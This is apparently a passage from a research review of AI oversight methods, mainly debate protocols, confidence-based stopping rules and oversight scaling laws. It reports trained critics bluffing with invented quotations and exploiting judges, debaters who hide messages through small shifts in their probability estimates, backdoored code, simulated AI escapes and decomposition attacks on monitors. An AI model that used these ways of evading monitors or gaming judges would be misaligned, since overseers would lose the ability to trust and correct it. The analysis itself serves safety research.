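Many methods save computation by stopping a check once the overseer is confident and continuing only where it is unsure. Suppose an overseer gives 1,000 verdicts. It is confident about 900, of which 27 are wrong, and unsure about 100, of which 40 are wrong. If a second check of the unsure cases corrects 30 of those 40 mistakes, accuracy rises from 93.3 to 96.3 per cent. The 27 confident mistakes remain, and more computation will not correct them under this rule, because it is used only on unsure cases. Their share of all mistakes rises from 40 to 73 per cent.

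The rule can harm some groups of cases more than others. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested classifiers that answer only when they are confident. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers answered fewer cases. On a set of celebrity photographs, however, accuracy fell for the worst-served group, because the classifier's most confident answers about that group were the most likely to be wrong. Another dataset contained chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around a lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube. It then tends to fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need treatment. An AI overseer that had learned to associate tidy work with correct work would have a similar weakness.

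Researchers who design stopping rules acknowledge the problem. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) states that no confidence threshold separates confidently wrong cases from easy ones. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which presents a method for cutting off a model's reasoning early, warns of premature conclusions where mistakes have serious consequences. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) object to stopping when several models agree, since agreement is not evidence that they are right.

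Confident mistakes can also escape an audit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examines cascades, in which a less expensive first judge keeps its confident verdicts and passes the rest to a second judge. The first judge's confidence gave some indication of its accuracy on most tests, but errors that both judges made were most common among its most confident verdicts. Skipping the second judge did no extra harm in those cases, since it would have made the same mistake. But a developer who used the second judge to spot-check the first would have missed those errors because the two judges agreed.

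Confidence can be a useful guide to where to spend an inference budget. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a cascade that sent 23 per cent of cases to a stronger judge was 90.2 per cent accurate, against 90.0 per cent for the stronger judge alone, at a third of the cost. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) argues that stopping by confidence also divides a reasoning budget better than giving every question the same allowance. These averages are compatible with the selection argument, which is that the remaining mistakes are in cases the rule doesn't select for further checking. The problem is worse if a system can learn to produce work that makes an overseer confident.

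### When the remaining failures change

A fixed check catches some kinds of failure and misses others. As a system improves, the remaining failures may be mostly the kinds the check misses, even if nobody is trying to fool it.

Guan, Zhang and colleagues observed this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026), using a simulated robot arm that had to place a cube in a tray. An AI judge decided from a camera image whether each attempt had succeeded. A common failure was a hover, in which the arm stopped while still holding the cube above the tray floor. If the cube was low enough, the tray's rim could hide the gap beneath it. The judge played no part in the training, which used only successes that the simulator had confirmed.

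| Percentage | Untrained | During training |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8 | 97.0 |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| Hovers that the judge accepted | 31.1 | 50.0 |
| Attempts that ended in an accepted hover | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The judge had not changed, but training had removed most of the hovers, and a larger share of those left were below the rim. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it.

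The change was an improvement on balance, because the robot made far fewer undetected errors. But a developer who still relied on the judge's original miss rate would have been overconfident. The evidence comes from one task and one judge, with only 175 hovers during training. More than half of the rise in the miss rate also appeared when the researchers refitted the robot's controller without selecting for success.

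A system has a stronger incentive to exploit what a check misses if training rewards it for passing or it has its own reasons to pass. People already exploit narrow checks. In what Pramod and colleagues call a decomposition attack, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, and a monitor that judges each request separately may find nothing to flag. A smaller budget probably makes such evasion easier, because the overseer reads less and so misses more. This is an inference, since the robot experiment did not vary the judge's budget.

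### The case for saving anyway

Money saved on each check can pay for more checks. The cheaper monitor in the earlier example misses 20 per cent of harmful cases when run on every case. If the original monitor costs twice as much and the developer can afford to run it on only half of the cases, it misses 55 per cent of all harmful cases.

Random checks are also hard to anticipate. A system can't save its bad behaviour for the actions no one will read unless it can predict which those are, as it could if reviewers always read only the first page. But random selection doesn't help a reviewer who can't recognise the failure. A judge with a poor camera angle will overlook a low cube however the developer picks the attempts to review. A random check may also come too late, for instance after an agent has sent private data to an outsider.

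A demanding check doesn't help if people don't use it. Irving and colleagues worried that developers would be less likely to adopt debate if it produced weaker systems than other training methods. Some OpenAI users avoided manual approval by turning off the sandbox, so the check was less strict in practice than it was designed to be.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, an agent and a human can settle on the least oversight that keeps the agent's behaviour safe. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The proof assumes that both players receive the same reward, which includes a penalty for safety violations, and that the human cannot overrule an agent that doesn't ask. It therefore supports light oversight of a cooperative agent, but not of one that tries to avoid oversight.

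### Telling harmful savings from harmless ones

Whether extra misses matter depends on how much damage each one can do before somebody corrects it. In *Low stakes alignment*, Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Let ρ be the most damage a single decision can do, and k the number of decisions the system makes before the developer can retrain it on new data. The stakes are low when ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. Average performance is then a reasonable guide, although Christiano warns that a situation can still deteriorate through thousands of small steps that people do not understand. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* relies on this condition and covers only limited use inside a company. A budget cut that is harmless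 in that setting could be dangerous for an agent that can leak data or damage equipment.

Where single mistakes matter, the most direct evidence would come from running the overseer with small and large budgets on the same cases, including enough harmful ones to compare how many it misses. If the overseer almost never catches a harmful case with the large budget that it accepts with the small one, using the small budget is probably harmless. For debate, Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after different statements. If the last permitted reply still often changes the verdict, the cap on replies is too low.

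A developer who stops checking once the overseer is confident also needs to inspect a random sample of the confident acceptances, using a source of truth that doesn't share the overseer's errors. To be 95 per cent sure that fewer than one in 1,000 is wrong, the developer would have to inspect about 3,000 without finding a mistake. The inspection has to look for evidence of specific faults. In a study described in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed silent defects because they ran generic checks instead. Another useful comparison, from Bouchard's *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026), is to send the same number of cases for further checking at random. If choosing cases by confidence does no better, confidence is not helping to find mistakes.

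Jones and colleagues forecast failures too rare to sample by estimating how likely each test query is to produce the bad behaviour, then extrapolating from the riskiest queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that the test queries resemble those in real use, so it doesn't cover a system or user that adapts to the check. The developer also has to repeat the measurements as the overseen system changes. Guan and colleagues recommend reporting undetected failures both as a share of all attempts and as a share of failures, along with how much the audit covered. They also recommend keeping some test cases close to the line between success and failure.

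## The view that the overseer's ability matters more than its budget

Another round of debate adds little if the honest debater cannot find the flaw in an argument, or if the judge does not recognise the flaw when a critic points it out. Support for putting ability ahead of budget comes from tests of AI verifiers, debates between people about physics, proofs about how many checks an argument needs, and games between weaker and stronger models.

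### Judges that cannot recognise a flaw

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 AI verifiers on 200 solutions to Olympiad-level mathematics problems, in which human experts had marked each of the 1,860 steps as right or wrong. The weaker verifiers marked nearly every step as right. The scores of one, Llama 3.3 70B, imply that it accepted about 98 per cent of the right steps and caught only about 10 per cent of the wrong ones. Verifiers that were better at solving such problems generally ranked higher, so a verifier may need some ability to solve problems before it can check solutions.

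A verifier can even give wrong answers higher scores. In *TMAS* (2026), a verifier from the same model family as the solver scored answers to 50 hard problems. Its scores averaged 0.854 on problems the solver never solved and 0.744 on those the solver sometimes solved. Repeated rounds of solving and checking did not remove this gap.

Adding judges may not help either. Suppose a wrong answer is so plausible that each judge has a 60 per cent chance of accepting it. Even if the judges decide independently, a panel of three that votes by majority will accept it 65 per cent of the time, and a panel of nine 73 per cent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns of this effect when AI judges share blind spots.

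As with the robot arm, a language model's remaining failures become harder to spot as it improves. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models make fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, and that verifiers catch their mistakes less often. Training can make this worse. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, debate training with current models leads debaters to exploit the judge by default, unless developers restrict the debaters.

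### Flaws that nobody can find

A judge who can evaluate any single step perfectly still needs someone to pick the right step to check. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. A dishonest debater could often build what Barnes and Christiano call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but the honest one can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

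The dishonest debater chooses a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument rests on several false claims that sound reasonable, and the debater does not know which ones they are.

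Suppose Alice defends a wrong answer with 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which one. The judge can assess any single step perfectly. If Bob knew which step was false, one check would be enough. Because he doesn't, k random checks find it with probability k/1,000. Six checks find it 0.6 per cent of the time, and a 90 per cent chance of finding it requires 900 checks.

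Now suppose instead that all 1,000 steps are sound and a dishonest Bob insists that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases, because nearly every step that anyone checks is fine. If the judge initially considers the two cases equally likely, the probability that the argument is flawed after k clean checks out of n steps is

(1 − k/n) / (2 − k/n).

After 50 clean checks out of 1,000, it has fallen only from 50 per cent to 48.7.

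Real judges also make mistakes. In the physics debates, the judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident about a single step to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable.

Honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones, so distrusting every long argument would not solve the problem. Two honest physics arguments reached around 30 claims each before the debaters had expanded even half of those claims. An expert may also know the answer from experience but be unable to justify it in short steps that a layperson can follow.

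Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or robust enough that a false conclusion would require many flaws. A developer with enough compute for the search might as well have the debaters write out the whole argument and run a checker over it. This undercuts the hope behind the 2018 theory, which assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power and could always find the flawed branch of an argument. However, the evidence is a set of worked examples without error rates, so it shows that people can build arguments whose flaws debaters can't find, but not how often trained models would.

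### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the honest opponent, Bob, has an easier job. He only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt and no longer has to find the false step.

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true.
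3. Alice picks one subclaim to examine further and predicts whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and at the last level a human judgement settles the matter.

Alice earns points by predicting the direction of Bob's errors, including inconsistencies between one round and the next. Larger errors earn more.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob can tell which one. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. She will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she obfuscates again in the next round, his error shrinks to about one point. So she gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

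The same rule can hurt an honest Alice. If her conclusion needs all of 100 subclaims to be true, Bob can lower each probability by one point and cast serious doubt on the whole, while making only tiny errors for her to exploit. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be stable. Let ε be the largest chance that any one subclaim's answer changes. The argument is ρ-stable if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most

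ρ × ε,

whatever the value of ε and however the changes are correlated.

For example, suppose we conclude that a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds do. Overturning that conclusion would require reversing the results of a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, so ρ is 4. For a chain of n steps that must all hold, ρ is n. Without stability, the protocol errs toward safety by rejecting honest arguments along with dishonest ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and leave the fuzzier evidence to the protocol.

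The guarantee against a dishonest Alice has other limits. It holds on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's computing cost includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This is 64 for two subclaims but about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists, because the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers. (The July 2026 version corrects an error in how an earlier draft defined stability.)

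*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces this with a simpler protocol whose guarantee covers every question. If Bob shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, favouring those on which the conclusion depends most. He doesn't need to know which subclaim is false. If Alice's answer is wrong, one debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, that probability is at least 1 in 64, whereas a full search would cover 970,299 claims.

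They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. A checker needs at least 80 queries to be right at least 90 per cent of the time about a chain of 99 independent steps. A critic who can recognise the false step unaided needs only one, because they know more about the steps than the black-box model allows. The required budget therefore depends on both the argument's structure and the critic's ability.

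### Training the protocol with real models

In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for the AAAI Summer Symposium, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. The prover and estimator both started as Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, and later runs used versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters. Two stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, replaced the human judge.

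Training ran for up to 100 iterations with the smallest model. After each batch of debates, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. Every fifth iteration, reinforcement learning updated the prover, rewarding it for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

Neither player clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. With the larger models, the estimator's errors still fluctuated heavily and the prover's reward stayed near zero. The run with the 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 iterations.

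Guan and Hou trace the failure to four assumptions in the theory that did not hold. The estimator did not learn reliable probabilities, the prover did not learn to exploit the estimator's errors, and the judge's feedback was noisy. Subclaims also drifted away from the claims they were meant to support, so the arguments were not stable. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator's probability estimates stayed near 50 per cent at every level, although it had access to the passage.

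The paper attributes these results to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models can learn from this kind of training, and argues that small models are not the whole explanation. The experiment can't establish this, because the models were weak, the debates were shallow, and no test contained deliberately hidden flaws. A simpler explanation is that the players could not do their jobs well enough for the incentives to matter. This fits the view that ability matters more than budget, but it leaves largely open whether capable models could make the protocol work.

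### Correct verdicts with hidden messages

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still influence the judge in ways nobody intended. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debater who must show that a bridge is unsafe and does so truthfully, but chooses evidence that hints at neglected maintenance even though nobody asked about it.

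Their proof concerns the 2024 protocol for uncertain judgements, in which Alice estimates the probability of each step's outcome. She can send a hidden yes or no by shifting every estimate slightly up or down. If the shift Δ is below 1/(16d), where d is 150 times the task's sensitivity K, it barely affects her chance of winning against an honest Bob. With K = 1, that allows a shift of about 0.04 percentage points. Over T rounds, the information she reveals grows at least in proportion to

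Δ² × T,

until the judge's record contains most of the message. At the largest safe shift for K = 1, this product reaches 1 after about 5.8 million rounds. A longer debate therefore leaks more.

The leakage result is a mathematical result about one strategy, not an observation of trained models. It assumes that every step's probability lies between 1 and 99 per cent, that Alice samples enough to make good estimates, and that the hidden question is uncertain beforehand. Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge Alice's average error over a window of W rounds, which exposes shifts of 1/(d√W) or more, so a window of 256 rounds reaches the 1/(16d) threshold. The judge must do more work, so a bigger budget helps here, but only because the designers knew what pattern to look for.

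### Measuring overseers against stronger systems

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, compared ability directly by having language models play against each other. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to escape oversight the Houdini. Each model received separate ratings for the two roles on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the ratings are E_G and E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

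1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent wins about 9 per cent of the time. The researchers measured general ability by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers. They fitted lines relating general ability to skill in each role, and used these to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

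| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games partly because a judge could score 50 per cent by guessing. Encouragingly, more able judges did better in the main debate test, while more able debaters gained no advantage over them. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, greater ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. This was because stronger models more often produced working backdoors, not because their backdoors were harder to spot.

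These success rates already assume the best number of nested oversight levels. In nested oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still, until the last overseer reaches the target. More levels make each step smaller, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the target is D points above the first overseer in general ability, and a Guard has an advantage of A points over a Houdini of equal general ability. If a point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role, n levels succeed with probability

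[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n.

For D = 500, the formula gives:

| Levels | A = 0 | A = 200 | A = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 15.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 18.4% | 65.3% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 16.4% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 13.5% | 64.6% |

If the overseer has no advantage at equal ability, extra levels of oversight only add chances to fail. With a 200-point advantage, two levels work best, but raising the advantage to 500 points helps far more than adding any number of levels. Engels and colleagues found that in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of levels grew with the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees. In Backdoor Code, two levels were best for a middle range of gaps and one level was best for larger gaps.

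The researchers calculated the percentages from fitted lines and assumed that the levels were independent, but one compromised overseer could help the next system escape. They asked models to act deceptively instead of training them to do so. They also did not vary how long an overseer could think, so their results compare ability with the number of levels but not with the number of tokens.

### How far a budget can replace ability

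An overseer's ability depends partly on its budget, because a model that reasons for longer can do things it otherwise could not. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B from low to high, its score rose from 59.7 to 70.9. The score combines the share of sound steps accepted with the share of faulty steps caught. The much larger gpt-oss-120B scored 61.5 at low effort and 74.6 at high, so the smaller model at high effort outscored the larger one at low effort.

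The benefit of extra computation depended on how the verifier used it. A majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort judgements from gpt-oss-20B was not meaningfully better than a single judgement. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is a sequential task, so reasoning longer about each step helps more than repeating a quick check.

A better critic can also make up for a weak judge, although Elasky and colleagues saw this only where the critic classified answers better than the judge and the judge checked the critic's claims. An overseer doesn't have to match the system it oversees in every respect. When three leading models checked their own solutions in *Hard2Verify*, they usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching faulty steps in its own work than in the other models' work, so self-checking is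 a poor substitute for an independent critic.

A developer could test whether budget or ability limits a judge by planting known flaws in realistic work, then pointing out the ones the judge misses. Suppose a judge with a small budget misses 40 of 100 flaws, and still misses 30 of those when shown where they are. A better search could then catch at most ten more flaws. If the judge catches many of the other 30 when it reasons for longer, its budget was too small. If the number of misses levels off however long it reasons, the developer needs a more able judge or a different kind of evidence.

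If the judge recognises the flaws once someone points them out, the problem lies in finding them. The developer can then give the honest critic more computation and see how many more flaws it finds. If a modest increase lets the critic go straight to most of them, the budget was too small. If the critic finds flaws only in proportion to the share of steps it inspects, it is searching at random, as it would with an obfuscated argument.

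## What further rounds and extra checks add to a debate

Researchers can test the three views by adding or removing speeches while keeping the question and the judge the same. Most have used questions from programming, logic and mathematics, where they can compare each verdict with a known answer.

### Hidden and visible evidence

The earliest tests asked people to judge short debates about the long passages in QuALITY. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* when they showed the passage to the debaters but not the judge. Debates between stronger models then helped weaker judges, even without training the debaters to be persuasive, and choosing more persuasive arguments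 helped further. Letting the judge ask questions made no significant difference.

Kenton and colleagues extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images, where the judge could see the whole problem. Debate still beat consultancy, but it clearly beat a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On the other tasks, the results were mixed.

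Some of the early gains therefore probably came from debaters passing on evidence rather than helping the judge check an argument. Every extra speech may teach a new fact to a judge who cannot see the document. If the judge already has all the evidence, debaters can only show where to look, and one good pointer may be enough.

### What one critique adds

Elasky and colleagues tested which speeches in a debate mattered. In their open debates, the proposer and the critic are copies of one stronger model. After the critic's opening, both speak in two further rounds before a weaker model judges the solution. The researchers also showed the judge the solution alone, the solution with only the critic's opening, and the solution with only the proposer's defence, which is open consultancy.

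They used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a solution must pass hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where a model must infer a rule from example grids and produce exactly the right output grid. Most of the proposed solutions were right, so the researchers measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each class of answer, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

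For wrong answers, precision is the share of the judge's rejections that were correct, and recall is one minus the miss rate. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for right answers and the F1 for wrong ones. If 60.8 per cent of answers are right, a judge that accepts them all is 60.8 per cent accurate but has a macro-F1 of 0.378, because its F1 for wrong answers is zero.

The table gives the macro-F1 for all five pairings. Alibaba makes the Qwen models and OpenAI makes the gpt-oss models. The numbers in the model names are parameter counts in billions.

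| Debater and judge | Task | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
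| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Full debate beat consultancy by 14.0, 14.0 and 15.7 points (hundredths of macro-F1) in the first three pairings. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first pairing shrank to 7.3 points, which the researchers consider the safer estimate. The differences in the last two pairings, 1.4 and −0.2 points, were too small to distinguish from chance, although a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points could have gone undetected.

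Most of the improvement came from the fall in misses, which was between 7.3 and 10.0 percentage points in the three pairings that gained. The drop seems to be a share of all verdicts, and it looks much larger as a share of the wrong answers. For the first Qwen pairing, the published macro-F1 scores and acceptance rates imply the following:

| Per cent | Consultancy | Full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 80 | 88 |
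| Right answers accepted | 95 | 95 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 62 | 33 |

Accuracy rose by about eight points while the miss rate nearly halved, although a third of the wrong answers still got through.

The critique had a different effect on Opus 4.5, which tended to reject correct solutions when it judged them without one. With the critic's opening, it accepted 33.3 percentage points more of the correct solutions and 8.5 points more of the wrong ones. Macro-F1 rose by 14 points, but on these puzzles a developer who cared mainly about not accepting wrong solutions would have preferred the judge without the critique.

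The researchers' June 2026 update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three more pairings on mathematics. A commenter on the update objected that macro-F1 favours a judge whose verdicts are more evenly split, so debate could look better even if both judges were guessing. The researchers recalculated the results with plain accuracy, and debate still beat consultancy by 7.6 points in the first Qwen pairing and by nearly 11 points in each of the Gemini and Opus pairings.

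### When a judge can use the critique

In Elasky and colleagues' study, debate helped judges only when the critic was better at classifying solutions than the judge alone and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

The first condition is stricter than it may seem. Every debater was better at checking solutions (76 to 91 per cent) than at producing them (60 to 74 per cent). But in the two pairings that gained nothing, the judge was already about as good at checking as the critic, so the critic could add little.

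To test the second condition, the researchers reviewed the judges' written reasoning. When a critic was present, the three judges that benefited worked through the solution themselves in at least 91 per cent of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in only 16 to 31 per cent of its correct verdicts with a critic, compared with 67 to 82 per cent without one. The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, showed a similar fall. A critique can therefore lead a judge to check less.

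This review covered only verdicts that the judge got right, so it left out cases where a bad critique had fooled the judge. The June update partly fills this gap by reporting the judge's recall, which reflects how often the judge reached the right verdict, separately for cases where the critic was right and where it was wrong.

| Debater and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
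| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

The 35B judge appeared to verify nearly everything, yet it did worst of the three when its critic was wrong. Critics probably make their mistakes on harder questions, so a judge would have struggled with some of these cases anyway. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that the judge is probably rubber-stamping much of the time. In the three pairings where the judge's score improved, it came within three points of the critic's. The single critique is therefore about as reliable as the critic, and the judge adds little protection if the critic is mistaken or dishonest.

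The experiment did not include a dishonest critic, since nobody told either debater to defend a falsehood. The commenter who questioned macro-F1 also said the setup sounded more like a grader with extra help than adversarial debate. Another reader pointed out that the judge and critic always came from the same model family, so they may overlook the same errors.

A better judge can partly replace the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the first pairing with the 122B model, the judge's score on solutions alone rose from 0.661 to 0.801, but its score with one critique stayed at about 0.847. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A developer who can run the large model only once per solution would have done better to use it as the critic for the small judge (0.846) than as the judge (0.801).

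Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, as the researchers acknowledge. The two conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more, or separate the effect of either from that of the models' general ability.

### What rebuttals add

Without the rebuttals, the judge reads two texts instead of six, with no measurable loss in macro-F1. In the three pairings that gained, the judge gave the same verdict with or without the rebuttals on 94 to 99 per cent of problems. On the rest, the improvements and new mistakes must have roughly cancelled out, so a developer interested in a particular kind of flaw would have to read those cases.

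In mathematics, judges performed worse when one side gave extra speeches. In the June update, adding the proposer's defence to the solution lowered the judge's macro-F1 from 0.641 to 0.535 for the larger Qwen pairing, from 0.750 to 0.682 for gpt-oss and from 0.625 to 0.541 for the smaller Qwen pairing. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that the longer defence led judges to agree with wrong answers.

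This makes consultancy a weak standard of comparison. With gpt-oss in mathematics, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy scored 0.682, which the update counts as a success for debate. But the judge scored 0.750 when it saw the solution alone, so the developer would have gained nothing by paying for a critic and two rounds of argument. On code, adding a second independent consultant made no clear difference to the larger Qwen pairing and lowered the smaller pairing's score from 0.694 to 0.638.

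Rebuttals were more valuable when the judge could do little reasoning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They then weakened the judge further by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written answer to fewer than fifty words. With one critique, the critic learned to bluff, inventing quotations and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. When the solver could reply, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The solver ended up nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and a single critique.

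If a developer has few tokens for the judge, an extra speech from the debaters can thus make up for some of the missing reasoning. The normal judge did not need the extra speech because it already performed well after one critique.

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, reached a similar result in 2026 without training any models. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. They selected the solutions that did best with the judge to imitate the pressure of training. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500 per question, so the main analysis covers only 28 questions.

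When the judge saw only the solutions, selecting its favourites lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Adding a critic removed this effect, and a rebuttal raised accuracy further on LiveCodeBench and on ARC-AGI-1, an easier version of the grid puzzles. Both debates also beat a solver that used the same number of extra tokens for its own reasoning. On mathematical proofs in Lean, a language a computer can check, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and using the tokens for more reasoning worked better.

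The judge in this experiment had to give its verdict in a single token, so it could not write out any reasoning. Rebuttals therefore helped most clearly when judges had almost no chance to work through a solution themselves, and gave no measurable benefit to judges that routinely did. This probably explains much of the disagreement between the experiments, but it can't explain all of it, because Qwen3-4B was also a weak judge and did not benefit from rebuttals. In mathematics, the score was lower with rebuttals (0.575) than without them (0.625).

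Selecting the strongest critiques and rebuttals made no clear difference in Arcadia's tests. But the debaters could not reason privately before speaking, and critics often listed several supposed flaws before they reached a real one. By then the judge had reason to distrust them. A single critique might help more than these results suggest if the critic had time to think first.

Longer debates also give a trained critic more room to manipulate the judge. In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. In a separate training experiment on competition mathematics, critics with two turns learned to call the solution correct in the first and attack it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge increasingly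 rejected correct solutions, even though the solver kept improving.

Dropping rebuttals is therefore a reasonable way to save compute when the judge can work through a solution, the critic is clearly better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and a test on the intended kind of task shows that the judge misses no more errors without them. The evidence is good for labelling single answers to code and logic problems. It doesn't cover long training runs against a judge that sees only one critique, on tasks without a known answer, or flaws deliberately designed to survive the first objection.

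### Adding judges

A developer can also spend more on judging. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared single judges with panels of three to seven. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three turns each about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules). Judges chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate about them and chose again.

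Debate raised the accuracy of individual human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy made no significant difference. The starting figure was low partly because the researchers had about half of the judges start with a false belief about the topic. Debate corrected some of those beliefs, but 57.6 per cent is not far above guessing. The paper also reports that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. That change was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that debate corrected the judges' beliefs more broadly.

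Results were mixed for AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both models' initial answers were far more accurate than the human judges', so there were fewer mistakes for debate to correct and more correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones.

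Adding human judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent when the researchers combined their choices by weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others. No panel method significantly improved the accuracy of AI judges, even when it had more judges. When similar models discussed the case as a panel, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

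### When a few checks are worse than none

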